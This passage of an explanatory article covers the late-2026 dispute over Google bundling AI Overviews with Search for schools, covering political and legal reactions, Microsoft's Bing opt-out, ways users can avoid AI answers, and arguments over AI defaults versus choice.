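Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the policy a "very cynical effort" to hold school districts hostage and said it was no coincidence that it came soon after the two largest districts had restricted AI. Schools already had to choose between Search with AI and no Search in July, before either district acted, though the timing does look suspicious. The new elements in November were the default and Google's public refusal to separate AI from Search. By then, Google had had several months to build a separate switch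 if it wanted one.

Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Google's parent company on November 9 demanding that it reverse the policy, according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*. Markey asked whether Google would let schools disable AI without losing Search. He also requested research on the AI features' safety and their effects on students' mental health, as EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026) reported. Two days later, students, teachers and parents protested across the street from Google's Chicago office.

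### The position in early December

On December 1, nearly 40 members of Congress demanded that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission investigate Google. *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (Charles, 2026) names Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal as the leaders. The lawmakers raised antitrust and student safety concerns, according to *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (Common Dreams, 2026).

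The antitrust complaint resembles a claim of tying, in which a company with power over one product makes customers take another with it. A tying case usually requires two separate products. Google has told schools that Search and AI are deeply integrated, and it could also use this as a legal defence by arguing that AI answers are how Search now works. Others can remove the answers without breaking the page, which would count against that argument.

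The same day, parents from eight states sued Google. They want a court to order it to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, Education Week reported. That order would go much further than Markey's request, because it would also stop schools that want Gemini from using it. A ruling is unlikely before January, so most districts will have to plan for the policy to take effect.

### Microsoft's off switch for Bing

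Microsoft took a different approach in the same month. It released a browser extension that removes the AI features from its search engine, Bing, and a search operator, "-ai", that users can add to a query to remove them from that search. The extension also makes Bing the browser's default search engine, presumably in part to turn people who want to avoid Google's AI answers into regular Bing users.

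Bing has far fewer users than Google and more to gain from people annoyed with its competitor, so Microsoft's decision is weak evidence that Google could do the same. But it shows that a large company with its own AI products can make AI features optional in its search engine. The operator is the better choice for anyone who wants to keep their existing default, though they have to remember to type it every time.

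### What a Google user can do

Adults who use Google at home have several ways of avoiding AI Overviews, but none is a permanent setting in the user's Google account.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the "Web" filter after a search | The overview and most other extras, leaving a list of links | Overviews on the next search |
| Setting the browser to open Google with the Web filter already on | The same, without the extra click | Overviews in Google's phone app and in searches from Google's home page |
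| Adding "-ai" to a Google query | Often the overview, but also pages that contain the word "AI" | Overviews whenever the trick fails, since it is not an official control |
| Installing an extension that hides overviews | Overviews in that browser | Overviews on other devices, or everywhere if Google changes its page design |
| Using another search engine | Everything on Google's page | Any AI answers that the other engine writes |

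The second method adds the code "udm=14" to the address of the results page. It takes a few minutes to set up and suits people who want links every time. The Web filter is better for someone who dislikes overviews only on certain subjects, such as health. With any of these methods, the results still include web pages written with AI.

Google has also tested a version of Search without AI Mode. This could be a step towards giving users a choice, or Google may only be measuring the feature's effect, as search companies often do by removing a feature for a small group of people. A page without AI Mode could still have an AI Overview at the top, so even a permanent version might not satisfy people who want only links.

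### Opt-outs for readers, publishers and training

Google's controls for website owners keep a site's content out of AI answers but don't turn the answers off for readers, as an off switch would. For example, a public swimming pool can use a setting in Search Console to withdraw its site from Google's AI features. People who search for the pool's closing time may still get an overview, but Google will have to write it from other pages, perhaps including an old timetable on someone else's site.

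The baths can also ask Google not to train Gemini on their pages, by adding an instruction for "Google-Extended" to a file on their website. Google introduced this control in 2023. It doesn't keep the pages out of AI Overviews, because Google treats those as part of Search. The system could still fetch and summarise the current timetable.

A user who chooses the Web filter sees no AI overview, but the filter doesn't change how Google uses websites' content for everyone else. Neither the publisher opt-out nor the training opt-out helps a school that wants its students to see only links, even if thousands of websites use them.

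### Who can turn off an office assistant

At work, administrators usually have the most control. Google Workspace administrators can turn Gemini on or off for all staff or for particular groups, and Microsoft 365 administrators can assign and remove Copilot licences.

Individual users have fewer options. In Gmail, they can remove Gemini's help with their mail by turning off what Google calls "smart features". But in 2025 the same setting also controlled older features, such as sorting promotional messages into a separate tab. Like the schools, though on a smaller scale, people who object only to the generated text have to give up something else they may find useful.

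Microsoft began adding an "Enable Copilot" checkbox to its desktop programs in early 2025. Users have to clear it separately in each program, which is tedious but gives them more precise control than Google's setting. Someone could keep Copilot for drafting text in Word and turn it off in Excel, where Microsoft advises against relying on its COPILOT function for calculations.

Neither company can let a worker avoid the assistant completely, because colleagues may still use it. A person who has turned off Copilot can still attend a meeting that a colleague uses it to summarise, or receive a report that it drafted. For meetings, a rule agreed by the team would be more effective than a personal setting.

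### The case for defaults and the case for choice

The argument for turning AI on by default is that people often benefit from features they would never look for. Few writers would have looked for a spelling checker, but many came to rely on it once it was in their word processor. In the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot trial, randomly chosen staff were about as satisfied as volunteers, which is some evidence that an assistant can please people who didn't ask for it.

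Agarwal and Sen found that people were just as satisfied with Google without AI Overviews, but much less satisfied when they got AI Mode for every search. Most people therefore seem not to mind whether they get overviews, but making AI the only option annoys many of them. The results also suggest that an off switch for overviews would do little harm to the people who used it.

Google's user figures count everyone who sees an overview, so they can't show how many people would keep the feature if they had a choice. The number of people who used an off switch wouldn't show this either, because many would never find the switch and others wouldn't bother to change the default.

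A default is easier to defend when people can reverse it without giving up much. The Gemini tab in Classroom was on by default, but an administrator could turn it off and keep the rest of the software. Under the November policy, Search is off by default, but an administrator who turns it on has to accept the AI answers as well. Schools would have more control if Google turned Search on for everyone and gave schools a separate switch for the AI answers.

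The case for choice is also stronger in schools because students don't choose the software and a quick answer can defeat the purpose of an assignment. A teacher may want a class to compare three sources on the causes of a war, even if an AI Overview could summarise them accurately. With a separate switch, the school could turn AI answers off for that class and leave them on for older students who are learning to check AI answers.
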